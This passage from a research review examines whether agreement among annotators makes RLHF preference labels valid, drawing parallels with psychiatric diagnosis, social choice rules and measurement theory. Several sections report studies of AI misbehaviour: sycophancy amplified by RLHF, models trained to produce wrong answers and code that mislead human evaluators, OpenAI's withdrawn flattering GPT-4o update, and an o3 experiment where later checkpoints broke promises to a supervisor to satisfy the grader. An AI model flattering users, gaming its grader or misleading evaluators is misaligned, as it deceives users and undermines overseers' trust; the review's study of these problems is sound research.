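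To tell learning from conformity, researchers could calibrate clinicians from two institutions in separate groups, using the same examples. If members of each group agreed more with each other but the two groups moved apart, their discussions would have produced local conventions. If both groups arrived at the same standard, they would more likely have corrected misunderstandings, although clinicians trained in the same tradition might also converge on a shared mistake.

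### Twenty Malaysians and 107 prompts

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for different standards outside psychiatry. They chose Malaysia because its ethnic, religious and regional groups may judge an answer in different but equally reasonable ways. For example, if someone asks when the country became independent, one Malaysian may accept 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Training that rewards a single preferred answer would drop one of these dates.

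The researchers took topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, used a language model to turn them into prompts, and had three models answer each prompt. The final data came from 20 participants. For each prompt, three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a brief reason. They could accept all three answers or none, whereas annotators in RLHF usually have to pick the answer they prefer.

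For 85 of the 107 prompts (79.4 per cent), at least two answers had majority support, meaning that at least two of the three participants accepted each one. Chua and colleagues call the additional answers a "hidden consensus" that choosing one winner would discard. They argue that these answers can reflect different valid viewpoints.

That percentage needs a baseline. Participants accepted answers in 625 of 963 ratings, so the acceptance rate, p, was 0.649. Suppose they had ignored the answers and accepted each one with that probability. The chance that a given answer would win majority support is

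q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.717

and the chance that at least two of a prompt's three answers would do so is

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 0.805

That predicts about 86 prompts out of 107, and the study found 85. The rest of the distribution, which one can work out from the published totals, is just as close:

| Answers with majority support | Prompts expected by chance | Prompts observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1 |
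| One | 18.4 | 21 |
| Two | 46.7 | 44 |
| Three | 39.4 | 41 |

Several valid viewpoints, general leniency or a batch of mostly unobjectionable answers could each have produced a figure of about 79 per cent. The match therefore does not prove that participants answered at random, and the figure is not evidence for any one of these other explanations.

Chua and colleagues considered whether participants had accepted answers indiscriminately. For each participant, they calculated the share of acceptances that went to answers with majority support, which ranged from 71 to 100 per cent. Participants who accepted more answers did not have noticeably lower shares. But people who accepted answers at random would pass this test too. Once one participant has accepted an answer, it needs only one more vote from the other two. If each of them rejects it with probability 0.351, the chance of getting that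 vote is 1 − 0.351², or 88 per cent, however many answers the first participant accepts.

Another of Chua and colleagues' results may come from how they broke ties. When they picked one winner per prompt, the first answer won 57 times, the second 36 and the third 14, although the second was accepted most often overall. They conclude that picking winners distorts which answers seem to have the most support. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place, and they say only that the rule for breaking ties may be arbitrary. If every tie went to the answer listed first, random acceptance would give the three answers about 56, 31 and 19 wins, so the first answer's lead could be mostly a product of the rule.

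The claim about viewpoints must therefore rest on the written reasons, and Chua and colleagues present four examples. In one, about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that balanced moral principle against career obligations. In another, about a village proverb, all three accepted practical cultural advice, and two also accepted an answer that read the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult.

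These reasons suggest that participants read the answers and had sensible grounds for accepting them. But in all four examples, everyone also accepted the winning answer, so a model that gave only that answer would have satisfied all three people. The examples show that a question can have several good answers, not that people hold incompatible standards.

Better evidence would come from pairs of people who each accept the answer the other rejects and who explain this by different values. If the same people split the same way on many prompts, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The study is too small to show such a pattern, because any two participants judged, on average, fewer than two of the same prompts. The answers may also have differed too little. The researchers told the models to agree with the prompt, disagree with it or weigh both sides, but on sensitive topics the models often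 gave similar, hedged replies.

The researchers' criticism of forced choice is still sound. In 225 of 321 cases, a participant accepted more than one answer, and a forced choice would have recorded only the preferred one. Also asking whether each answer is acceptable would let a developer distinguish a bad answer from an acceptable one that came second.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

Public preference datasets contain a lot of disagreement that developers could keep. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an estimate that annotators disagreed on more than 30 per cent of examples in two such datasets, and that fewer than a quarter of those disagreements came from error alone. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined individual ratings from one of the two, HelpSteer2, and found that 24 per cent of examples had received both low and high scores for helpfulness.

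A distributional reward model can keep this information by predicting a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. If half of all annotators would give an answer 1 and the other half 5, such a model can predict peaks at both scores, while an ordinary reward model would predict about 3.

Simple choices between answers may not contain enough information to train a variance-aware reward model, because nearly indifferent annotators and firmly divided ones can produce the same three-to-two split. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding rough labels of each answer's quality.

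Other methods learn separate rewards for groups or individuals. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), all annotators share a few scoring functions, but each annotator has their own weights for them. Of the three psychiatrists, A might have a large weight on avoiding harm and B on empathy. The personal reward models form a pool of possible jurors.

A chatbot still has to give one answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes conditions under which the best single model for several types of user is the one that maximises their average reward, so developers return to averaging. Finding that model may also require knowing each annotator's type, which datasets often don't record. Developers have more options if they know who will use the chatbot. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a crisis service could give more weight to clinicians whose outlook suits crisis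 work, but the developer of a general chatbot can't know whether the next user is curious or in danger.

These methods may preserve mistakes along with real differences. If psychiatrist C had simply misread the rubric, a reward model fitted to C's scores would learn the misreading as if it were a clinical philosophy. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, point out that few models of annotator disagreement separate signal from noise. Their own model uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic differences. It recovered the correct labels better than traditional methods, but only in tests on synthetic data, where those labels were known. With real annotators, it could keep an error shared by a whole group as that group's viewpoint, and remove the labels of a thoughtful person who disagrees with their group as noise.

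Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used a statistical model in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* to separate several sources of variation, including hard items, biased annotators and passing noise. They found evidence of each in a dataset of judgments about how sentences relate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that repeated judgments help researchers distinguish an ambiguous item from an annotator's stable tendency. Neither the psychiatrists nor the Malaysian participants judged the same answer twice.

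Developers can postpone the decision by storing individual ratings alongside any consensus. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle high-risk mental health conversations, merges 51,146 clinician ratings into 16,157 consensus labels, but its database keeps the originals. Jafari and colleagues also suggest sending the answers that divide experts to a person for review. If psychiatrists disagree about a reply to someone who is suicidal, that review is useful whether one of them misread the reply or they want different things from a chatbot.

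## When annotators agree on the wrong answer: flattery, confidence and length

Storing every annotator's rating preserves their disagreements, but it doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. Researchers have studied several qualities that can win people's approval whether or not an answer is good, chiefly agreement with the user, a confident tone and length.

### Answers that agree with the user

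Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated whether preference labels encourage it. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model used these features to predict which answer the annotators had preferred. It was right 71.3 per cent of the time on new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

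Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but its effect was small. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance. The annotators leaned towards the agreeable answer when other things were equal, but they did not generally choose flattery over truth.

In that dataset the annotators had written the users' messages themselves, so they were favouring answers that agreed with their own views. Two annotators with opposite politics could share this habit and still disagree about a particular answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested judges who had not written the messages. For each of 266 misconceptions stated by a user, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive one that agreed.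 They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher for 45 per cent of the hardest misconceptions. The test was deliberately tough, since each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

AI graders may be worse than people at rejecting flattery. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that human annotators favoured sycophantic answers about half the time, while AI graders did so about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

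### Answers that sound confident

Checking facts takes effort, so annotators may judge an answer by how sure it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) by giving language models hidden instructions to write authoritatively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 outputs, and the authors carefully checked 300 of those outputs.

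The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the authors did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. They also thought that cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the authors found that they contained fewer. (Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

In a similar experiment, Hosking and colleagues measured how well crowdworkers agreed about errors. For factual errors, agreement was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic related to kappa that usually gives higher values when a label is rare. They call this good agreement, but a developer could not have told from it that a confident tone was hiding mistakes from most of the crowdworkers.

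Ratings of overall quality correlated at 0.68 with other people's ratings of assertiveness. Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't prove that tone raised the scores. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. That fits the worry that training on such ratings makes models more assertive, but the models differed in many other ways.

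### Long answers

The annotators who scored only by length were an extreme case. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer matches 57.1 per cent of human labels from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and 57.7 per cent of those from PRISM. That is only 7 or 8 points better than chance, and some of this preference is probably justified, because longer answers are often more complete. But the paper also cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length in the labels.

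Some newer reward models no longer favour length, at least in mathematics. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models picked the correct solution to a school maths problem when it was either concise or padded:

| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution wordy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
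| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of these, did far better when the correct solution was wordy. The others did better when it was concise, so they seem to be biased towards shorter answers. When the researchers corrected for length, DeBERTa's accuracy fell to about 46 per cent in both conditions, no better than guessing. Most of its success had apparently come from favouring longer answers, though the correction may have removed other useful information too.

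Removing one bias also may not solve the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when a reward model has several biases, correcting one can make training exploit the others more.

### Why a larger panel can make a label worse

Suppose a flattering false answer is persuasive enough that each annotator, judging independently, has a 60 per cent chance of preferring it to a correct one. For an odd number of annotators, n, the chance that a majority prefers it is the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of

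(number of ways to choose k annotators from n) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(n − k)

| Annotators voting | False answer wins | Two separate panels give the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 5 | 68% | 57% |
| 25 | 85% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 96% |

When annotators share a bias, averaging their ratings leaves the bias the same size, but taking a majority vote can enlarge it. When it does, adding more annotators makes the label more repeatable but also more often wrong.

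By the same arithmetic, adding annotators makes the majority more accurate when each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. If each has a 40 per cent chance of preferring the false answer, the majority of a group of 25 will prefer it only 15 per cent of the time. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences as one way to improve reward models. This should help for most of the misconceptions they tested, because their crowdworkers usually preferred the correction.

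Real datasets probably contain both pairs that most annotators judge correctly and pairs that most get wrong. Suppose each annotator has a 30 per cent chance of error on four-fifths of the pairs and a 60 per cent chance on the rest. With one annotator per pair, 36 per cent of the labels are wrong. Taking the majority vote of 25 annotators halves that to 18 per cent. But on the pairs that most annotators get wrong, the error rate rises from 60 to 85 per cent, and these pairs account for more than nine in ten of the remaining errors.

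### Random and systematic errors in training data

Reward models learn patterns from labels, so the damage from labeling errors depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) showed this with a simulation in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, then corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, creating versions with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000 items against both the corrupted and the correct labels.

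When the mistakes were random, the network could disregard them even at very low kappas, because they contained nothing to learn. It was in fact more accurate than the usual test suggested, since it was sometimes right when the corrupted label was wrong. With enough data, then, a low kappa can be fairly harmless. (Random errors still have a cost. In Wu's experiments with swapped labels, they shrank the gaps between reward scores.)

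When the simulated annotators overused one of the five labels, the network learned to overuse it too. The network then seemed more accurate than it was, because the test labels contained the same mistake. This happened only below a kappa of about 0.55 when the correct labels were very strongly related to the features the network used, but it could happen above 0.8 when the relationship was weak. Many researchers in the field had treated a kappa of 0.8 as a guarantee of good data.

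The same can happen when developers test a reward model on preference labels held back from training, because those labels contain the annotators' biases too.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest a check that uses only the items on which two annotators disagree. If one annotator's labels predict the other's on those items, the disagreement has a pattern. The check could reveal that one annotator habitually takes rhetorical questions for real ones when a colleague does not, but it can't detect a mistake that both make on the same items, because it leaves out items on which they agree.

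### What training adds to a flawed label

A poor criterion for depression can mislead clinicians for decades, but depression does not change to fit the criterion. Some patients may learn which symptoms to report, but psychiatry has nothing like reinforcement learning's search for outputs that score well. If flattery raises the score, training will tend to make the model flatter users more.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training makes a model more sycophantic. Under light training pressure, sycophancy increases if the original model's sycophantic answers score higher on average than its answers that correct the user. Under heavy pressure, a few sycophantic answers with very high scores can increase it, even if most sycophantic answers score badly.

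Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of annotators prefer the answer that agrees. As with the earlier three-to-two vote, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of agreement by about 58, so the model then agrees about 94 per cent of the time. If only 40 per cent of annotators preferred agreement, the rate would fall below 1 per cent. Training on the majority verdicts of 25 annotators would make the gap between the two scores about four times as large, whichever answer most annotators preferred.

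Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. In their prompts, a user suggested a wrong answer or objected to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements received a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

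### Do people approve more wrong answers after RLHF?

An answer that exploits a reward model may still look absurd to a person. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training also makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

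| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were correct barely more often than before RLHF. In programming, training had favoured code that passed the kind of test people tend to write. One incorrect program passed every test the evaluators tried but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The program from before RLHF passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, but evaluators could more easily tell it was wrong.

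In the programming task, evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with whether the program was correct (0.49). Their correlation with whether the program passed the two simplest tests was also higher, at 0.59. Evaluators probably agreed partly because they relied on similar easy tests.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems with the story task's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site. The code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the training examples did not contain enough information to determine the answer, and the reward models did not see the stories at all. Training could therefore reward persuasive arguments but had almost no way to reward correct ones.

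When the researchers supplied the full stories, used a newer model and made some other changes, RLHF with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. This is good evidence that preference labels can track quality, because the general reward model had learned from ordinary people's preferences, while the correct answers came from separate readers with no time limit. When they restored the missing-text problems but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

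*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original authors. They say that cutting text short is common in reinforcement learning, and that withholding the story imitates people who don't have time to check a long article. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended.

The critics seem right that the story experiment was a poor imitation of normal RLHF. But they did not repeat the human evaluations, so the finding that people approved more wrong answers still stands for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. The critics also doubt that the coding problems explain most of the effect in programming. Together, the results suggest that RLHF improves answers when the source of the reward has enough information to recognise a good answer, and otherwise mainly makes them more persuasive.

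### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, though each had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

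Before the release, the standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. The dissenting testers were right in this case, but a majority vote would have overruled them.

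This is the company's own early account, and it gives no figures for how much the thumbs-up data contributed. Users were also judging their own conversations, which annotators often don't do, so flattery may have influenced them more. But the company also mentions a reward signal that had kept sycophancy down, which is another reason to think that some rewards track something better than approval.

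### Where sycophancy begins

Preference labels are probably not the only source of sycophancy, or even the main one in some models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a test of whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, all three finished models were less sycophantic than they had been before any fine-tuning.

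These results weaken the case against preference labels, but they don't rule out human annotators as a source of sycophancy. Developers of open models often use AI judges for preference labels, as the makers of Tülu 3, one of the three models, did. The example answers used in fine-tuning can also come from older chatbots that had gone through preference training, and the new model may inherit some of its sycophancy from them.

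The training stage at which sycophancy arises may also depend on the kind of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Even models with no fine-tuning shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt endorsed, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. But those models mostly kept their answer when a user simply objected to it, while every fine-tuned version changed its answer more often. Some of these fine-tuned versions had not yet gone through preference training, so imitation of example answers seems to be enough to make models give in to objections more often.

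### Following the grader instead of the developer

Training can also teach a model a more general habit than flattery, that of working out what its grader rewards and supplying it. A model with this habit could exploit whatever flaws the grader has. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run, which included no safety training.

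The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task no matter what, while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that neither could complete without breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
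|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended far more on the documents' claims about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, later versions tended to favor the grader's coding style preferences more strongly over those of users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents gave users and developers conflicting preferences and involved no grader, the results changed comparatively little during training.

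The training run focused on capabilities, so the result doesn't show that RLHF on ordinary preference labels has the same effect. It also doesn't show how the released o3 would behave. But the result points to a problem that better agreement among annotators would not solve. If a grader rewards exactly what developers want, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developers will behave identically. Højmark and colleagues could tell them apart only by changing what the model had learned about the grader and seeing whether its behaviour changed.

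## Tests of whether an agreed label measures something real

Annotators who share a taste for flattery or confident prose will agree with one another, so agreement can't reveal the mistake. Critics of the DSM made a similar complaint about diagnoses. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts define the labels by consensus.
2. Agreement between raters is the main check on the labels' quality.
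3. Raters can agree on a label that does not measure what they think it measures.
4. Therefore, a label can pass its main check and still be invalid.

The conclusion follows, but it is only a reason to look for other evidence. It doesn't show that any particular label is invalid.

### How far the premises hold for preference labels

A committee decides by consensus what "major depression" means, but nobody votes on whether a particular patient has it. Developers who use majority votes for preference labels often define "helpful" loosely and let several annotators settle each case. Critics can read the DSM's criteria and object to them, but before they can object to the criteria behind a preference label, they have to infer them from the annotators' choices.

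*MME-Safety* (2026), a test of how safely models respond, used GPT-4o to label its data and compared the results with majority votes among 35 annotators. GPT-4o matched the majority's view of how risky an item was 94 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.90. The researchers concluded that their method enabled "trustworthy evaluation and dataset construction". The figures show that GPT-4o can stand in for these annotators, but not that the responses with the worst scores would do the most harm.

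Developers also test finished models on benchmarks, but these too can fail to measure what they are supposed to. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences and warned that weak links between a benchmark's tasks and the ability it is meant to measure can lead to poorly supported claims. It offers a checklist for establishing construct validity.

Raters can agree on a faulty measure, as the examples of length and flattery showed. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes a less obvious case. Nine language models rated social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, most with five possible answers. On a scale that works, each step up requires a more hateful comment. On the question about violence, the steps were out of order, which means that at least one answer was never the most likely choice, however hateful the comment. The models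 still agreed well on this question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, even though its five answers did not mark five degrees of violence.

### Whether annotators can be wrong about a preference

A psychiatrist who diagnoses schizophrenia is saying that the patient has a condition that would exist even if nobody had named it. In *Our closing argument in defense of psychiatric diagnosis*, Pies and Ruffalo argue that the experience of psychiatric illness exists "independent of our ability to identify it". They treat each proposed condition as a hypothesis that researchers can test against outside evidence, such as the course of the illness. On this view, all psychiatrists could be wrong about the same disorder.

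It is much less clear that annotators could all be wrong about which answer they prefer. Suppose people compare two poems about autumn, and nearly all of them choose the one that rhymes. If the developer only wants to know which poem people like, there is nothing else for them to get wrong. Similarly, if people enjoy longer answers, a label that favours length measures their preference correctly, and anyone who calls this a bias is assuming that the developer wanted to measure something else. This is the most serious difference between diagnoses and preference labels. If it applied to every preference label, psychiatry's trouble with validity would have little relevance to them.

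Developers usually ask annotators which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, so a label can be wrong even when all the annotators agree on it. For example, an annotator who chooses an answer with a dangerous drug dose as the more helpful one has made a mistake, even if everyone else chose it too.

Diagnosis also depends partly on values. In *Diagnostic Validators and the Question of What Really Exists*, Ghaemi and Ruffalo point out that psychiatrists found it useful for much of the twentieth century to view homosexuality as a mental illness. They use the example to show that a useful category can be false, but it also shows a limit of psychiatry's validators. Sexual orientation is a real and fairly stable attribute, so a follow-up study might well have supported the category. The mistake was to call it an illness, which is partly a judgment about what is bad for people. The labels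 "harmful" and "helpful" in AI training mix facts and values in the same way.

The validity of a preference label depends on what the developer wants it to measure. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his plan to put his savings into a restaurant. One answer praises the plan, and the other warns that the rent is too high.

| Target | Question about the two answers | When the label is valid |
|---|---|---|
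| What this annotator likes | Which would the annotator rather read? | The choice comes from a preference the annotator really has |
| What a population would endorse | Which would the public want a chatbot to give? | The label matches what those people would accept under stated conditions |
| What is true, safe or good for the user | Is the rent too high, and which answer leaves the man better off? | The label depends on those facts |

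Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs that an annotator's personal preference is genuine: it lasts, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person chooses, and fits the person's related attitudes. Even a genuine preference can depend on what the annotator believes about the model. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants compared videos of simulated driving. When the researchers changed participants' beliefs about the driving system's abilities, the participants' preferences changed too.

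If a label is meant to show what a population would endorse, the raters should be a suitable sample of that population, and a few dozen contractors are unlikely to be one. The developer also has to decide what people should know before they answer. People might want encouraging chatbots until they hear from users who lost their savings after a chatbot encouraged them.

If the target is what is true or good for the user, psychiatry's argument that agreement does not establish validity applies in full. Every annotator could prefer the praise even though the rent is too high.

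### Whether preferences should be the target

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) defend combining many people's judgments if developers do it deliberately, using social choice theory (the study of how to turn many people's preferences or judgments into one decision). They expect fairer systems that more people accept, and more accurate feedback on factual questions because a diverse group is less likely to overlook something important. The gain in accuracy depends on the question, since a majority vote makes matters worse when most people are wrong.

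They give an example in which 23 people rank three options:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, which gives two points for each first choice and one for each second choice, C wins with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. An instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Because these results form a cycle, the method drops the narrowest one, A's win over B, and B comes first.

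Each option wins under one of the three rules, even though every person's ranking is clear and nobody has made a mistake. Which option the group "really" prefers depends on the rule, so better measurement could not settle it. Borsboom and colleagues' first condition for validity is that the thing measured must exist. A group's preference can fail that condition even when every member has a preference.

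Developers who pool everyone's comparisons into one reward model are using a voting rule, perhaps without noticing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites work showing that this practice is equivalent to the Borda count. Conitzer and colleagues point out that under this rule, adding a near-copy of one option can change which option wins. A chatbot's candidate answers are often near-copies of one another.

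The rule for combining ratings also affects whether annotators report their views honestly. An annotator might think an answer deserves 3 out of 10 but expect two others to each give it 6. By giving it 0, the annotator can pull the average down from 5 to 4. The median would stay at 6, so the annotator would gain nothing by exaggerating.

Conitzer and colleagues are wary of attempts to correct annotators' biases. They ask whether the "true" values behind biased answers "correspond to anything real in the world", and whether someone could use such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. The warning is fair, because correcting for a preference for longer responses makes sense if the label should measure accuracy but overrules the annotators if it should measure what they like.

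Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target. They argue that people form preferences from their values and reasons, that preferences change, and that some are unacceptable. In their view, RLHF annotators judge how good an answer is of its kind, rather than reporting what they would want as users. For example, they may judge how well it meets a standard such as harmlessness. A model can learn the standard from these judgments, but the judgments are only evidence of it.

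In one example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, but the same people might think, all things considered, that the model should not write them. In another, most annotators fail to notice certain antisemitic tropes, so a majority vote passes text that will hurt people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most affected, partly because they tend to know more about the effects.

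They would replace preferences with standards that suit a system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and have everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. But people who negotiate may still disagree, and they then need a rule for reaching a decision. Social choice theory studies such rules, and Conitzer and colleagues already discuss how to combine people's views into a set of written principles. A survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), describes the aim as finding fair principles for including the different values people hold, which both groups could probably accept.

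Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still seem to differ from Conitzer and colleagues on whether a well-run vote can settle a question of value or only provides evidence about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view, that a vote is only evidence, seems right for most of the labels developers now collect, because developers ask about helpfulness and harm and describe the trained model as helpful and harmless, not as popular with annotators. Conitzer and colleagues' approach fits questions on which there may be nothing to discover beyond the result of the vote, such as how formal a chatbot should be.

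### Tests that go beyond agreement

Psychologists and psychiatrists developed different ways to test validity. According to *Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity*, the DSM never adopted the psychologists' methods. AI developers can borrow from both.

The most direct test compares the label with an outcome. Kendell and Jablensky describe how Kendler divided the evidence used to validate psychiatric diagnoses into what comes before an illness, such as family history, what accompanies it, such as psychological test results, and what follows it, such as relapse or response to treatment. For a chatbot's answer, the most informative evidence is usually what follows, such as whether the user's program ran or the tap stopped dripping.

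*When AI Colludes* (Tahseen, 2026) describes a case where a label conflicted with something like an outcome. Researchers affiliated with Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. But users who give feedback are not typical, and the researchers rated potential harm rather than actual harm. Passing an outcome test shows that a label carries information about that outcome, but it may be the wrong outcome to test. For example, people may return every day to a chatbot that is bad for them.

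Developers can also ask the same question by different methods, as Campbell and Fiske recommended. They could compare annotators' choices with separate ratings, with users' opinions a week later, and with which answer people use. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) compared one person's ratings of demographic disparity in 160 pairs of texts with those of two AI judges, and found correlations from 0.21 to 0.35. The low correlations may partly reflect inconsistency in the human ratings, because the person gave exactly the same score only 54 per cent of the time when eight items were repeated. Agreement between the methods would have shown that the result did not depend on one way of asking, but not that they measured fairness, because, as the paper acknowledges, people and AI judges can share a bias.

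A third check is whether the label follows an irrelevant feature more closely than it follows the construct. A developer can compare helpfulness ratings with word counts, or pad an answer and see whether its rating rises. If the rating doesn't rise, padding is probably not driving the label, but tone or formatting might be. The check covers only the features that researchers think to test.

The label should also mean the same thing to different groups of people, a property called measurement invariance. Suppose two pupils are equally good at arithmetic, but one has never seen cricket and struggles with a question about cricket scores. The question has differential item functioning, which means that people from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly even when they have the same level of the construct. Researchers test for this by comparing people from each group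 who gave similar answers to other questions, because a gap in average marks could just mean that one group is better at arithmetic.

The same method works for raters. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) introduced the ten-question scale that Sachdeva and Boudol later gave to language models. It uses this equation:

log odds of choosing the next answer up = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for that answer

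A rater with high severity is less likely to call a comment hateful. Questions such as whether a comment supports genocide have high difficulty because few comments do. Estimating these terms separately lets researchers tell whether a comment was rated hateful because of its content or because the rater readily sees hate.

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used the scale to test whether raters' severity depended on whom a comment targeted. They studied 4,276 annotators who had rated both comments about Black people and comments about white people. With the other terms held constant, the typical Black annotator's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were 1.42 times as high for comments about Black people as for comments about white people. For the typical white annotator, the ratio was 0.97.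 If both annotators had a 50 per cent chance of choosing the more hateful answer for a comment about a white person, then for an equally hateful comment about a Black person, the Black annotator's chance would be about 59 per cent and the white annotator's about 49 per cent.

Krippendorff's alpha didn't reveal this, because it was similar among Black annotators, among white annotators and across the whole group. The test doesn't show who was right, so Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias". Black annotators may recognise insults that others miss. The test also can't detect an error that every group makes equally, because the estimate of how hateful a comment is comes from the same raters.

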